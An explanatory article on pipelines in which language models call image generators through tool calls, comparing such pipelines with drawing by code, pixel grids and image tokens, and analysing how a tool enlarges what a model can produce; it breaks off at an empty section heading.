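# Language models that call image generators: what the combination can make and how to measure it

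## Language models, image generators and tool calls

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers have connected the two so that a chat assistant can provide pictures even if its language model outputs only text. The language model writes a prompt, ordinary software passes it to the image generator, and the picture appears in the conversation. HuggingGPT, a 2023 research system, extended the idea to models for many other kinds of task. The practice is now very common. ChatGPT's image feature and OpenAI's image models for developers together produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

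A pipeline consists of a language model, the models and programs it can call, and the software that connects them. The language model is the controller, which interprets the request, plans the steps, calls other models and decides when to stop.

### What a language model outputs

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters in English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Microsoft's *Understanding tokens* describes how the model generates text in a loop. The model selects one token to continue the text so far, appends it, and uses the lengthened text as input for selecting the next. It outputs only tokens, whether it is writing a poem, a computer program or an instruction to other software, and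 the effect of those tokens depends on the person or program that reads them.

Input is less restricted than output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as input for every current model in its Claude family, and text as output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same for that model and marks the interface for generating images "Not supported", but includes image generation among the tools the model can use. Both companies' models can therefore examine a picture, including one that another model has just made, but cannot output one directly.

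### What an image generator does

Most high-quality image generators use diffusion, a method that learns to turn random noise into pictures. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a common version in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. During training, the developers blend a clean image x₀ with random noise ε to get xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where t runs from 0 (all image) to 1 (all noise). A neural network receives the blend, t and the image's prompt, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise at t = 1. It uses the network to predict that direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until t reaches 0. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains that each step moves the noisy image towards the average of the clean images consistent with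 it and with the prompt.

An image generator needs more than a denoising network. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba that has three parts. An encoder converts the prompt into numbers, the denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. The compressed version is 16 times smaller along each side, so the network processes a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels as a 64 by 64 grid. The encoder is itself a language model, Qwen3-VL, with its weights frozen. The denoising network uses Qwen3-VL's internal representation of the prompt, and Qwen3-VL writes no text. So "controller" and "image generator" are names for roles in a pipeline, and an image generator may well contain a language model.

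One prompt can give many pictures because the starting noise varies. A random number generator produces the noise from a starting number called the seed, so a new seed gives new noise. The same seed and settings should give nearly the same picture. However, Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to a widely used diffusion library, warns that even an identical seed does not guarantee identical results, because hardware and numerical shortcuts also introduce randomness. Some services do not let users set the seed. Black Forest Labs (BFL), which makes the FLUX generators, accepts a seed for its FLUX.2 models and for the small FLUX 3 Image Klein, but not for the full FLUX 3 Image. Because the same prompt can give a wide range of pictures, a difference between two pipelines compared on one picture each may be due only to chance.

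### How a tool call works

A language model that outputs only tokens needs tool calls to do anything beyond writing. A tool call is structured text in which the model names an outside program and the arguments to give it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own"; surrounding software acts on the call.

OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps, with a weather service as the example. The developer's application sends the model a user's question about the weather in Paris and a list of available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description, and a schema that specifies its arguments and their types. The model responds with a call containing the name `get_weather`, the argument "Paris" in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), and an identifier. The application runs the code for that tool. It sends the output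 back to the model under the same identifier, and the model writes either its answer to the user or another call. A controller can therefore make a long chain of calls, with the result of each available when it writes the next.

The tool's code may run on the developer's machine or on the model provider's servers. In either case, the controller doesn't need to know how the tool works. Anthropic notes that when a developer defines a tool, Claude receives the schema and the returned result but never the implementation. Whether a tool looks up a temperature or paints a landscape, the controller receives it as a name, a description and parameters to fill in. The ability to paint the landscape is entirely in the tool, but the controller can still use it badly, for instance by leaving half of the user's request out of the prompt.

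### One request through OpenAI's interface

OpenAI's documentation for its image generation tool gives an example in which a developer sends one request to the Responses API, the interface programs use to reach OpenAI's models. The request sets GPT-6 Astra as the main model and gives it one tool, image generation, which is set to use the model `gpt-image-2.5-sunburst`. The user's prompt asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf".

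GPT-6 Astra receives that text. By default it can call the tool or reply in words, and the developer can force the call with a setting. If it calls the tool, it first writes a new version of the prompt, and the GPT Image model generates a picture from that version. The response to the developer includes a record of the call. Its `revised_prompt` field holds the new wording, and its `result` field holds the picture in base64, an encoding that represents any file as a string of ordinary characters. GPT-6 Astra does not write this string. A few lines of the developer's code decode it and save the picture as `otter.png`.

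The documentation's sample of a revised prompt is an illustration, and the text beside it names an older model, GPT-5.5, as the example of a main model. The user's wording is ambiguous, since the scarf could belong to the cat or the otter, and the revision resolves this with the sentence "The otter is wearing an orange scarf." It also adds details the user did not mention, making the animals "cute and friendly" and the style "warm, heartwarming". Assigning the scarf interprets the request, but the mood is a guess about the user's taste, and a user who wanted something like a plate from a natural history book would have to ask again. The sample does not compare a picture made from the original wording with one made from the revision, so it shows what rewriting adds to the prompt but not whether it improves the picture.

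The user can then ask for changes, as in OpenAI's follow-up example, "Now make it look realistic". By default, the tool can either edit the existing picture or generate a new one, but the developer can set in advance which it does.

The language model and the image generator are separate products. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, the page for the faster of the two current image models, lists text and images as input and images as output. A developer can leave out GPT-6 Astra and send a prompt straight to the same image model through the Image API, which OpenAI's *Image generation* recommends for making a single image from a single prompt. A developer who uses the Responses API instead pays for the main model's tokens as well as the image generation. The language model's contribution is unusually easy to isolate, at least in principle, because the generator is available with or without it.

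Some failures come from the generator, whatever the prompt. OpenAI warns that its image models can struggle to place text precisely, keep a recurring character consistent across pictures, and position elements exactly in a layout. GPT-6 Astra could write a flawless description of a seating plan and still get back a picture with the chairs in the wrong places. A request can also fail because of a content filter rather than either model. OpenAI checks both prompts and finished pictures against its content policy, and a blocked request is little evidence of what the controller or the generator can do.

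### Claude with generators on Hugging Face

In OpenAI's example, one company makes both models, but a guide from Hugging Face (2025) combines models from different companies, with Anthropic's Claude as the controller. Hugging Face hosts AI models from many developers, along with Spaces, which are small web applications that run them. Claude reaches the Spaces through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting language models to tools. Under the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the application that runs the language model requests a list of tools from a server and then sends it calls. The specification also allows the server to return an image, again in base64.

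The guide connects Claude to two generators: FLUX.1 Krea, which aims to produce natural-looking photographs, and Qwen-Image, which is good at putting legible text in pictures. The user can then ask Claude to "use Krea" for a picture of a garden with a Victorian house. Hugging Face gives three reasons for going through Claude instead of using the generators directly. Claude can help write a more detailed prompt, it can look at the result and help improve it, and the user can switch generators at will. Hugging Face is a vendor promoting its own service, and the guide supports these reasons with example pictures but no measurements.

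It suggests a simple experiment. One of its sample requests asks Claude to have both generators make the same street scene, with "Hugging Face" as graffiti on a wall. Claude and the user's request are the same for both pictures, so if the graffiti is legible in only one, the most likely explanation is a difference between the generators. However, Claude might have written each generator a different prompt, and the noise will differ in any case.

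The way the software connects the two models also affects what the controller can do. Hugging Face's MCP server has a setting that removes pictures from the results, for applications that handle images poorly. With the setting on, the image generator works as before, but the server no longer sends Claude a picture to inspect. In October 2025, after the guide appeared, Anthropic revised its policy on connectors, and users then had to add the Hugging Face server by hand for image generation. BFL now runs its own MCP server, through which Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants can call FLUX 3 Image.

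### Three ways to get a picture

A call to another model is only one way for a language model to answer a request for a picture. It can also write code, which a renderer such as a web browser draws. Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?* explains that Claude does not generate photos or illustrations as image generators do, but builds diagrams, charts and interactive visuals out of HTML and SVG, two text formats that browsers display. And some models have image tokens: their vocabulary contains tokens that stand for pieces of a picture, and a decoder that belongs to the model converts a run of them into pixels. (OpenAI also charges for its GPT Image models by the "image output token". Those tokens come from the image model, and GPT-6 Astra's own output is still text.)

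Pictures made from code or from image tokens are native outputs. The language model's tokens specify the picture, and a renderer or decoder produces it. When the controller calls an image generator instead, its tokens specify much less. The revised prompt about the cat and the otter is 26 words long, or about 35 tokens, while a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels has more than three million colour values. The generator uses its training and the starting noise to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the whiskers and the lighting.

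The question is whether connecting a language model to an image generator, with nothing else changed, lets it produce any picture that it could not produce natively under any input. An SVG file can colour each pixel separately, so some SVG file exists for every picture. We therefore count a picture as one the model could produce natively only if the model would write such a file under some input. GPT-6 Astra can output at most 128,000 tokens in one response, far fewer than one for each pixel. But code can be much more compact than a list of pixels, so the length limit does not settle the question.

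If such pictures exist, we still need to work out how much the controller and the image generator each contributed. The image generator might have made the same picture from the user's own words, in which case the controller did little more than pass them on. Or it might have needed a prompt that few users would have thought to write. Other pictures may require several models in sequence, with a controller that inspects each result before making the next call. The contributions are harder to separate when the image generator also interprets the prompt. BFL notes that FLUX 3 Image plans the prompt before it renders anything, so if the scarf ends up on the cat, either the controller or the image generator could have made the mistake.

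## What a language model can draw without another generator

The pictures a language model can make on its own are the baseline for judging what an image generator adds. Any capable language model can draw by writing code, but only some can generate image tokens.

### Drawing by code

Besides SVG and HTML, a language model can draw in TikZ, a format for figures in scientific documents, or write a 3D script, which builds objects from geometric shapes. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of 3D scripts, the model's whole response is one Python file, which the modelling program Blender runs. The renderers for all these formats follow fixed rules. A browser, for example, has no information about what a chair looks like, so the model must specify every shape.

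The SVG code below draws part of a seating plan. OpenAI's image models can misplace things in this kind of picture.

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 100">
  <rect x="60" y="35" width="80" height="30" fill="tan"/>
  <circle cx="80" cy="20" r="8" fill="navy"/>
  <circle cx="120" cy="20" r="8" fill="navy"/>
  <text x="100" y="54" text-anchor="middle" font-size="12">Table 4</text>
</svg>
```

The canvas is 200 units wide and 100 high, and coordinates start at the top left corner. The `rect` line draws a table from x = 60 to x = 140 and from y = 35 to y = 65. Each `circle` line draws a chair with a radius of 8 units. For the first chair, the browser colours every point where (x − 80)² + (y − 20)² ≤ 64. If the browser shows the plan 2,000 pixels wide, that one short line of code produces a chair covering about 20,000 pixels. The label is legible because the browser takes its letters from a font. The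 model can move a chair by changing one number, and the rest of the picture stays the same.

A photograph of the same table would have wood grain, reflections and soft shadows, and almost every pixel would differ slightly from its neighbours. The model would have to write code for all of that detail, or for a procedure that produces it. This is possible in principle, because code can include loops and random numbers, and Blender can calculate how light falls on a scene. But the model still has to work out the shapes and materials, and a face needs far more of them than a seating plan.

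### Early tests

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues drew attention to language models' ability to draw by writing code when they showed a unicorn that GPT-4 had drawn in TikZ. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) cites their work as evidence that language models can produce plausible drawings of objects this way.

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested the ability more systematically in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024). They asked models to draw named concepts by writing code in several programming languages, then rendered the code. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drew complicated scenes more accurately in TikZ and Processing, a language for visual art, than with two Python drawing libraries. The drawings were coarse. The models struggled when a concept required several shapes in a particular arrangement, and all of them had trouble drawing digits.

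*SVGenius* (2025) tested 22 models on 2,377 tasks, and every model did worse as the SVG code became more complex. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (April 2026) still classed generating SVG from text as "Unsolved", with GPT-5.4 ahead of Gemini 3.1. Changing an existing drawing seems to be easier than making one. In *VectorGym* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88.07 for editing SVG code and 73.85 for converting a sketch into SVG, although a picture to be edited is already mostly right at the start.

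Some of these limits came from training, not from the formats. *TikZilla* (2026) trained small models on better TikZ data, and even one with 3 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o on automatic measures and in human judgements. Language models therefore differ in what they can draw with code, and results from 2024 are weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can draw.

### What GPT-6 Astra draws well and badly

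*How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures GPT-6 Astra drew with code to pictures from OpenAI's image models GPT-image-1 and GPT-image-2. The 200 prompts ranged from photographic scenes to diagrams. Astra wrote programs for Canvas 2D, a drawing interface in web browsers, and could inspect and revise the result over up to 12 responses. A judge model checked each picture against a list of requirements, such as the right objects, counts, positions and wording. In a separate test, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose between Astra's picture and GPT-image-1's. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a tie or a disagreement between the two judgments counted as half a win.

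| Kind of picture | Requirements met by GPT-6 Astra's code | By GPT-image-1 | By GPT-image-2 | Astra's win rate against GPT-image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 76.5% | 76.8% | 85.4% | 13.0% |
| People and other organic subjects | 81.1% | 80.1% | 93.6% | 6.0% |
| Objects and 3D | 82.0% | 67.1% | 87.0% | 24.4% |
| Stylized illustration | 88.5% | 74.7% | 92.4% | 35.2% |
| Design and symbols | 94.6% | 58.1% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
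| Overall | 85.8% | 68.8% | 90.7% | 47.7% |

For people and other organic subjects, Astra met about as many requirements as GPT-image-1 but almost always lost the direct comparison. Its pictures mostly included the right things but looked unconvincing. In comparisons of particular qualities, Astra's Canvas drawings won 77.6% on typography, but only 18.0% on the behaviour of light, 15.4% on anatomy and 13.1% on materials.

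Letting Astra see its work made little difference. It met 83.0% of the requirements when it drew without seeing the canvas and 85.6% when it could look. With four times the budget it reached 86.8%, but the judge preferred the longer run's pictures only 50.5% of the time. A better renderer didn't solve the problem either. When Astra built its scenes in Blender, which simulates light, its win rate on light rose only to 24.0%, and it won none of the overall comparisons on people or scenes. The obstacle seems to be describing a convincing face or landscape in code.

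Zhou and colleagues relied mostly on automated judges, with little human checking. The direct comparisons also used GPT-image-1, which is much older than OpenAI's current models, so the gap in realism is probably wider today.

Other tests of recent models also give mixed results. In *VibePrevisBench* (2026), 11 models wrote Blender code for 3D scenes that change over time, with up to four hours per task to render previews and make corrections. GPT-6 Astra came first with 77.7, just ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5.5, but at least one model scored 90 on the benchmark's rule-based check of the scene in only 35 of the 242 tasks. In *PainterBench* (2026), a test of visual creativity, GPT-5.6 Luna's SVG drawings averaged 0.40 for recognizability, compared with 0.53 for a human sample. The same model scored 0.33 when it drew through tool calls instead of SVG, so results depend on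 the drawing interface as well as the model.

Models look better in informal tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who asks new models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, praised Gemini 4 Carbon's "funky but workable bicycle design". The subject suits drawing with code because a bird on a bicycle can be charming without being realistic.

A model that scores low on ordinary prompts may still be able to make the picture with different input. When Zhou and colleagues also gave Astra a reference image and written procedures for drawing in charcoal, watercolour, oil or Chinese ink, it produced recognizable copies with strokes and washes that suited each medium. They show selected examples without scores, but better instructions evidently extend what the model can draw.

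### Drawing one pixel at a time

Language models can also draw by naming the colour of every pixel instead of describing shapes. In *PixelBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for a palette of up to eight colours and a grid of numbers that refer to it. They scored the drawings by having a model that matches pictures to text pick each drawing's label from 500 candidates. It picked the right label for 87% of GPT-6 Astra's 16 by 16 icons and 94% of its 64 by 64 icons. Most of the other models did worse at 64 by 64 than at 32 by 32. On larger grids, GPT-5.6 Sol filled large areas with single colours, Claude Opus 5 sometimes repeated details mechanically, and Gemini 3.6 Flash began to leave out the subject.

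Zhang and colleagues also gave the models photographs to copy, which is an easier test of what they can output because the input contains the whole picture. At 64 by 64, software correctly matched 76% of Astra's copies to their originals among 100 photographs, compared with 78% for an ordinary pixel-art algorithm. On a measure of similarity in appearance, where 1 is a perfect match, Astra scored 0.326 and the best conventional algorithm scored 0.543. The algorithms also had to use small palettes, so the eight colours do not explain the difference. Astra's copies kept improving up to 128 by 128, the largest size tested.

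A 1024 by 1024 picture has 64 times as many pixels as a 128 by 128 one. At one token per pixel, Astra's limit of 128,000 tokens per response would allow a square of about 357 by 357. Zhou and colleagues avoided the limit by requesting each pixel of a 128 by 128 *Mona Lisa* in a separate session, 16,384 in all. The assembled picture has a pale oval face, dark hair and a dark torso in the right places, but no clear facial features. The pixels could not be coordinated across sessions, which must have reduced the detail. Even so, more room for output is not enough to make a language model generate photographic images.

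### Models with image tokens

Image tokens make realistic pictures much easier, because the decoder does more of the work. The developers first train an image tokenizer, which has an encoder E and a decoder D. The encoder turns an image I into a sequence of tokens z = E(I), and the decoder turns the tokens back into an approximate copy, D(z). The developers then train a language model on sequences that mix text and image tokens. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) gives the training objective as minimizing

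L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where each xᵢ may be a text token or an image token. This is ordinary next-token prediction with a larger vocabulary. Such a model is called autoregressive, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Suppose a tokenizer has 16,384 different image tokens and uses one for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels then takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. At 14 bits per token, that is about 57,000 bits, compared with about 25 million for the uncompressed picture. The 64 by 64 grids in *PixelBench* also have 4,096 entries, but each entry only gives a single pixel one of eight colours. An image token represents one of thousands of patterns, which the decoder has learned from its training images to combine into fur or wood grain.

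*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a system that draws with both image tokens and formats such as SVG. It treats all of them as code and calls the decoder a "learned renderer". The comparison is useful, but unlike a browser rendering an SVG file, the decoder adds a great deal that the language model did not specify. The tokenizer also limits what the language model can express. According to *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), a tokenizer that reconstructs images accurately may still produce tokens that are hard for the language model to learn.

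Many decoders are themselves generators. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes fully autoregressive models, such as Chameleon, from models that use one network to predict text and denoise images, such as Transfusion. It also describes models, such as BLIP3-o, in which a language model passes numerical representations of an image to a separate diffusion model. BLIP3-o looks much like a controller with an image generator, except that the language model doesn't pass a written prompt to the diffusion model.

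One test for native output is what the decoder receives. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) presents UniAR, whose diffusion decoder receives image tokens but no text, so the language model has to determine the picture's content and layout. The decoder of an earlier model, X-Omni, also receives the user's prompt. If X-Omni's language model left a requested scarf out of its tokens, the decoder could add it from the prompt, and the picture would no longer depend only on the language model's output. UniAR therefore fits our definition of native output better, although its diffusion decoder can still vary the fine detail from one run to the next.

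### GPT-4o and Gemini

With commercial models, outsiders often cannot tell what the decoder receives, or even what kind of decoder it is. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that accepts text, audio, images and video and can output text, audio and images. ChatGPT users did not get its image output until March 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. It also contrasts this autoregressive model with OpenAI's earlier DALL·E generators, which used diffusion. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says the company trained its models on images and text together.

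These statements don't specify what kind of decoder GPT-4o uses. A sample picture in the launch post shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels. The diagram's words come from the picture's prompt, so they are weak evidence about GPT-4o itself, although some readers took them as a hint.

Outside researchers have tried to infer the design from GPT-4o's pictures. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) used a classifier to distinguish the output of diffusion decoders from that of autoregressive ones, and it consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion. *VTBench* (2025) argues for a unified autoregressive model, because when GPT-4o had to copy an image with unreadable text, it tended to replace the text with real words, as a language model might. But a diffusion generator with a language model as its encoder, like Qwen-Image-2.0, might do the same.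 The two findings are also compatible, since an autoregressive model could produce tokens that a diffusion decoder turns into a picture. *GPT-ImgEval* favours this design, which also fits OpenAI's description, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

ChatGPT also reached this "native" feature through a tool call. The addendum describes a chat model that can refuse to start image generation, and a filter that acts after a call to the "4o image generation tool". If the tool ran the same network as the chat, the picture was native and the call was only an implementation detail, but if it ran a separate version trained for images, ChatGPT was already a pipeline. Users could not tell which was the case. During the launch, some still got pictures from DALL·E, and Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* pointed out that nothing in ChatGPT showed which model had made a picture. OpenAI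 later added a note to the DALL·E pictures.

Google's Gemini image models are a more current example. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes the model sold as Nano Banana 2, which builds on the language model Gemini 3 Flash, belongs to a "natively multimodal" family, and returns both images and text. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Flash image*, lists thinking and web search as supported but function calling as unsupported. Developers therefore cannot give the model another image generator to call, and any picture it returns comes from Google's own system.

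How that system turns tokens into pixels is not public. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the "rendering model" as undisclosed. The article gives limits of 4,000 tokens and 4096 by 4096 pixels per image. If the language model generates those tokens, each one accounts for more than 4,000 pixels at the largest size, so the decoder must be supplying most of the fine detail.

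### Thinking mode in ChatGPT Images

In April 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Images a thinking mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), this mode adds reasoning and tool use to image generation, so it can search the web, turn a short request into a researched plan, and generate several images from one prompt. The limit is eight images, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. Without thinking mode, the same image model, GPT Image 2, generates the picture with less preparation.

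The system card mentions OpenAI's "reasoning stack" and, separately, the text and images that go into an "image generation tool". The most natural reading is that a language model does the research and planning and then calls GPT Image 2. Thinking mode would then be a controller and an image generator under one product name, much like the pipeline developers can build with OpenAI's image generation tool. OpenAI does not say this outright, and the image model may also do some reasoning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test in which the newer image models had to answer questions by writing their reasoning and a final answer inside a picture. That would be an odd test if the models could only draw what a controller had already worked out.

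OpenAI's prices do not reveal the architecture either. The Decoder reports a price of $30 per million image output tokens and $0.211 for a high-quality picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, which implies about 7,000 tokens. A picture of 1024 by 1536 pixels is 50% larger but costs $0.165, or about 5,500 tokens. The tokens therefore cannot each represent a patch of fixed size, and they may only be a billing unit.

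The baseline therefore differs from model to model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude can draw on their own only by writing code, and nothing they produced in these tests comes close to a photographic portrait. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image already makes photographic pictures, so a second image generator would need to add something more specific, such as a style or a degree of control that Gemini's own decoder lacks.

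## Why adding a generator enlarges the set of possible outputs

A language model could in principle output a photographic portrait, because base64 can represent any picture file as text. GPT-6 Astra's portraits in code were unconvincing, but tests on a few hundred prompts cannot rule this out. An uncompressed picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes about 4.2 million base64 characters. Compression shortens the file, but the model still has to write it correctly. If the file takes 100,000 tokens and the model has a 99% chance of writing each one correctly, the chance that the whole file is correct is about 10⁻⁴³⁶.

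The pixel grids that Zhang and colleagues requested are small picture files of this kind. All of Astra's grids had the required format and size, but they are tiny compared with a full-size photograph. To show that an image generator adds anything, we need a definition of "possible" that excludes outputs a language model could produce only by extreme luck.

### Support and empirical support

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, use two definitions that separate what is possible from what is reasonably likely. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model responds to the input x with the output y. The model's support contains every output with a probability above zero:

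supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0}.

Its empirical support contains only the outputs that are at least as likely as a chosen threshold ε:

supp(p, ε) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ ε}.

A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability, so its support contains almost every text within its length limit, including the portrait's file if that is short enough. The empirical support is far smaller. Because probabilities add up to 1, it contains at most 1/ε outputs for any one input, or a million if ε is one in a million.

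### How a tool expands the empirical support

Lin and Xu compare a language model alone, with probabilities q, to the same model connected to a deterministic tool, with probabilities p. Such a tool always returns the same result for the same call, and their main example is a Python interpreter. They present a theorem that for some ε and some family of problems, supp(q, ε) is a strict subset of supp(p, ε), so the connected model can produce everything there that the model alone can, and more.

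For the first half of the proof, the connected model can answer without calling the tool, so it can still write any text that the model alone can write.

The second half uses a random oracle, an imaginary function H from cryptography. For each new input, H returns a string of m bits picked uniformly at random, and it returns the same string whenever that input comes up again. Suppose the answer to a problem must contain H(x). The connected model calls the tool and copies the result. Without the tool, the model can only guess, and it has a probability of 2⁻ᵐ of being right. For a full answer y* that contains H(x), therefore,

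q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) × 2⁻ᵐ.

If the connected model gives this answer half the time and m is 256, the model alone gives it with probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Any ε between those two values puts the answer inside the connected model's empirical support and outside that of the model alone. Lin and Xu's conclusion that the plain support also grows doesn't follow, because 2⁻ᵐ is above zero.

Most real tools are more predictable than a random oracle. A language model could in principle work through a Python program step by step in words, because the program follows known rules. Lin and Xu's second theorem covers such tools by limiting the number of tokens. A strategy is feasible under a budget B if the model has some chance of carrying it out in a text of at most B tokens, including the tool's input and output. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, but describing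 every check in words takes many millions. For any budget, some problems are large enough that the strategy is feasible only with the tool.

### Does the proof work for pictures?

The first half of the proof is incomplete because it shows only that the connected model can still write each text, not that it writes the text often enough to pass the threshold. Suppose a language model that receives a request for a diagram writes one particular SVG file 2% of the time. A developer then connects an image generator, and the model calls it for 90% of such requests and otherwise writes as before. The SVG file then appears only 0.2% of the time. If the threshold ε is 1%, the file is no longer in the empirical support. In general, if the model skips the tool with probability c and then writes as before, p(y|x) ≥ c × q(y|x). We can then guarantee that the connected model's empirical support includes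 the original model's only if we lower the connected model's threshold to cε.

Lin and Xu's own experiment contains losses of this kind. They gave two versions of the language model Qwen3-8B 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version trained to use Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The versions also differed in training, and chance may explain some of the losses.

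For our purposes the gap is easy to close, because the producible set includes the outputs for every possible input. If a user asks for SVG, or a developer leaves the generator off the list of tools, the language model can draw as it did before.

Seeds cause a different difficulty. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo has 4,294,967,294 seeds by default. If the software picks one at random and each gives a different picture, any particular picture has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, even with a fixed prompt. With ε at one in a million, the pipeline's empirical support would contain none of the generator's pictures, which is absurd. One remedy is to let the controller set the seed, which makes the generator nearly deterministic. Another is to add up the probabilities of all the pictures that would satisfy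 the request and compare the total with ε. Lin and Xu call determinism "a convenience, not a necessity" and extend their argument informally to noisy tools.

The random-oracle step is harder to apply to image generators. H(x) is unpredictable by definition, but a language model can predict much about a generator's picture of a cat. To match the picture exactly, it might have to work through the generator's calculations in text. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small generator by current standards, has 860 million parameters, and each pass through its network uses nearly all of them. At one token per parameter, a single denoising step would fill more than 6,700 responses of Astra's maximum length.

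However, the language model might write a short program that draws an equally convincing portrait by a different method, and Lin and Xu's theorems do not rule that out. For photographs, the claim that a generator adds something therefore rests on tests such as those by Zhou and colleagues. Astra's programs fell well short in those tests, but a better language model could change the result.

### How many pictures a prompt can reach

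The number of distinct inputs also limits what the generator can produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.61 bits, so a 100-token prompt carries at most about 1,661 bits. A 32-bit seed raises the total to about 1,693. If the same prompt and seed always give the same picture, 100-token prompts can produce at most about 2¹⁶⁹³ different pictures. But a 1024 by 1024 picture in 24-bit colour has about 25.2 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 25.2 million possible pictures, and one text call with such a prompt can reach only a minute share of them. A prompt would need at least about 1.5 million tokens to be able to specify every possible picture.

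By the same count, a response of 128,000 tokens can carry about 2.1 million bits, so a language model's code could in principle specify far more pictures than a 100-token prompt. But almost all possible pictures look like television static. The generator's advantage is that training concentrates its output on the few that look like photographs, paintings or designs.

The available inputs may limit a generator's outputs more than the network does. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) argue that a typical diffusion model with deterministic sampling can produce any picture, given the right starting noise. They give no practical way to find that noise, and a user who can choose only among four billion seeds cannot supply it.

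Users rarely care about every bit. Weissman (2023), in *Toward Textual Transform Coding*, argues that the number of bits a description needs depends on "the amount of nuance in the story being told" and not on the number of pixels. In one experiment Weissman recounts, a student described a photograph to another by text chat, and the second student reconstructed it. For most types of image, human judges rated the reconstructions above WebP, a common compressed format, at a similar number of bits. DALL·E 2 also made pictures from a 23-word description of a laughing woman in a green shirt, and Weissman thinks they might be good enough for some uses.

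*Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* (2025) cites work that used text to represent images at fewer than 0.003 bits per pixel while preserving their meaning. For a 1024 by 1024 image, that is about 3,100 bits, or fewer than 200 tokens. A short prompt can therefore be enough to depict a laughing woman in a green shirt, but not a particular woman whom the generator has never seen, because words convey the exact shape of a face poorly. *Text + Sketch* (2023) gives a pretrained generator a compressed sketch along with the prompt, and the sketch can specify outlines that the prompt leaves open.

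### Editing, code and chained models

A pipeline can also exceed the limit of a single prompt by making several calls. If the controller makes k calls, each editing the previous picture, the prompts carry up to 1,661 × k bits in total. Reaching every possible picture would therefore take at least 15,000 calls, and probably far more, since different edits can lead to the same result.

A reference image raises the limit on how many different outputs a pipeline can produce, because the image can contain millions of bits of information. But if the user uploads a nearly finished picture, the generator has little left to do. A claim about what a pipeline can make is therefore informative only if it specifies what the user supplied.

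Code can add what image generators do badly. A controller could request a photograph of a ballroom, then write SVG that places table numbers over it at exact coordinates. If the generator can make m different backgrounds and the code can make n different overlays, the pipeline can make up to m × n combinations without either model having to produce the whole picture.

Chaining calls also lets one picture shape the next. *WorldCast* (2026) describes a pipeline in which GPT-6 Astra controls Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's image models, to show successive states of a scene. The pipeline starts with a pool of input images. For each state, Astra writes a prompt and selects and orders reference images from the pool. Nano Banana Pro makes one picture from these, and the software adds it to the pool and shows it to Astra. Each call to Nano Banana Pro is independent, so any continuity must come from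 Astra's prompts and its choice of references. If a vase cracks in the second picture, Astra can use that picture as a reference for the fifth, and the crack can stay in the same place even if no prompt describes its shape.

### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

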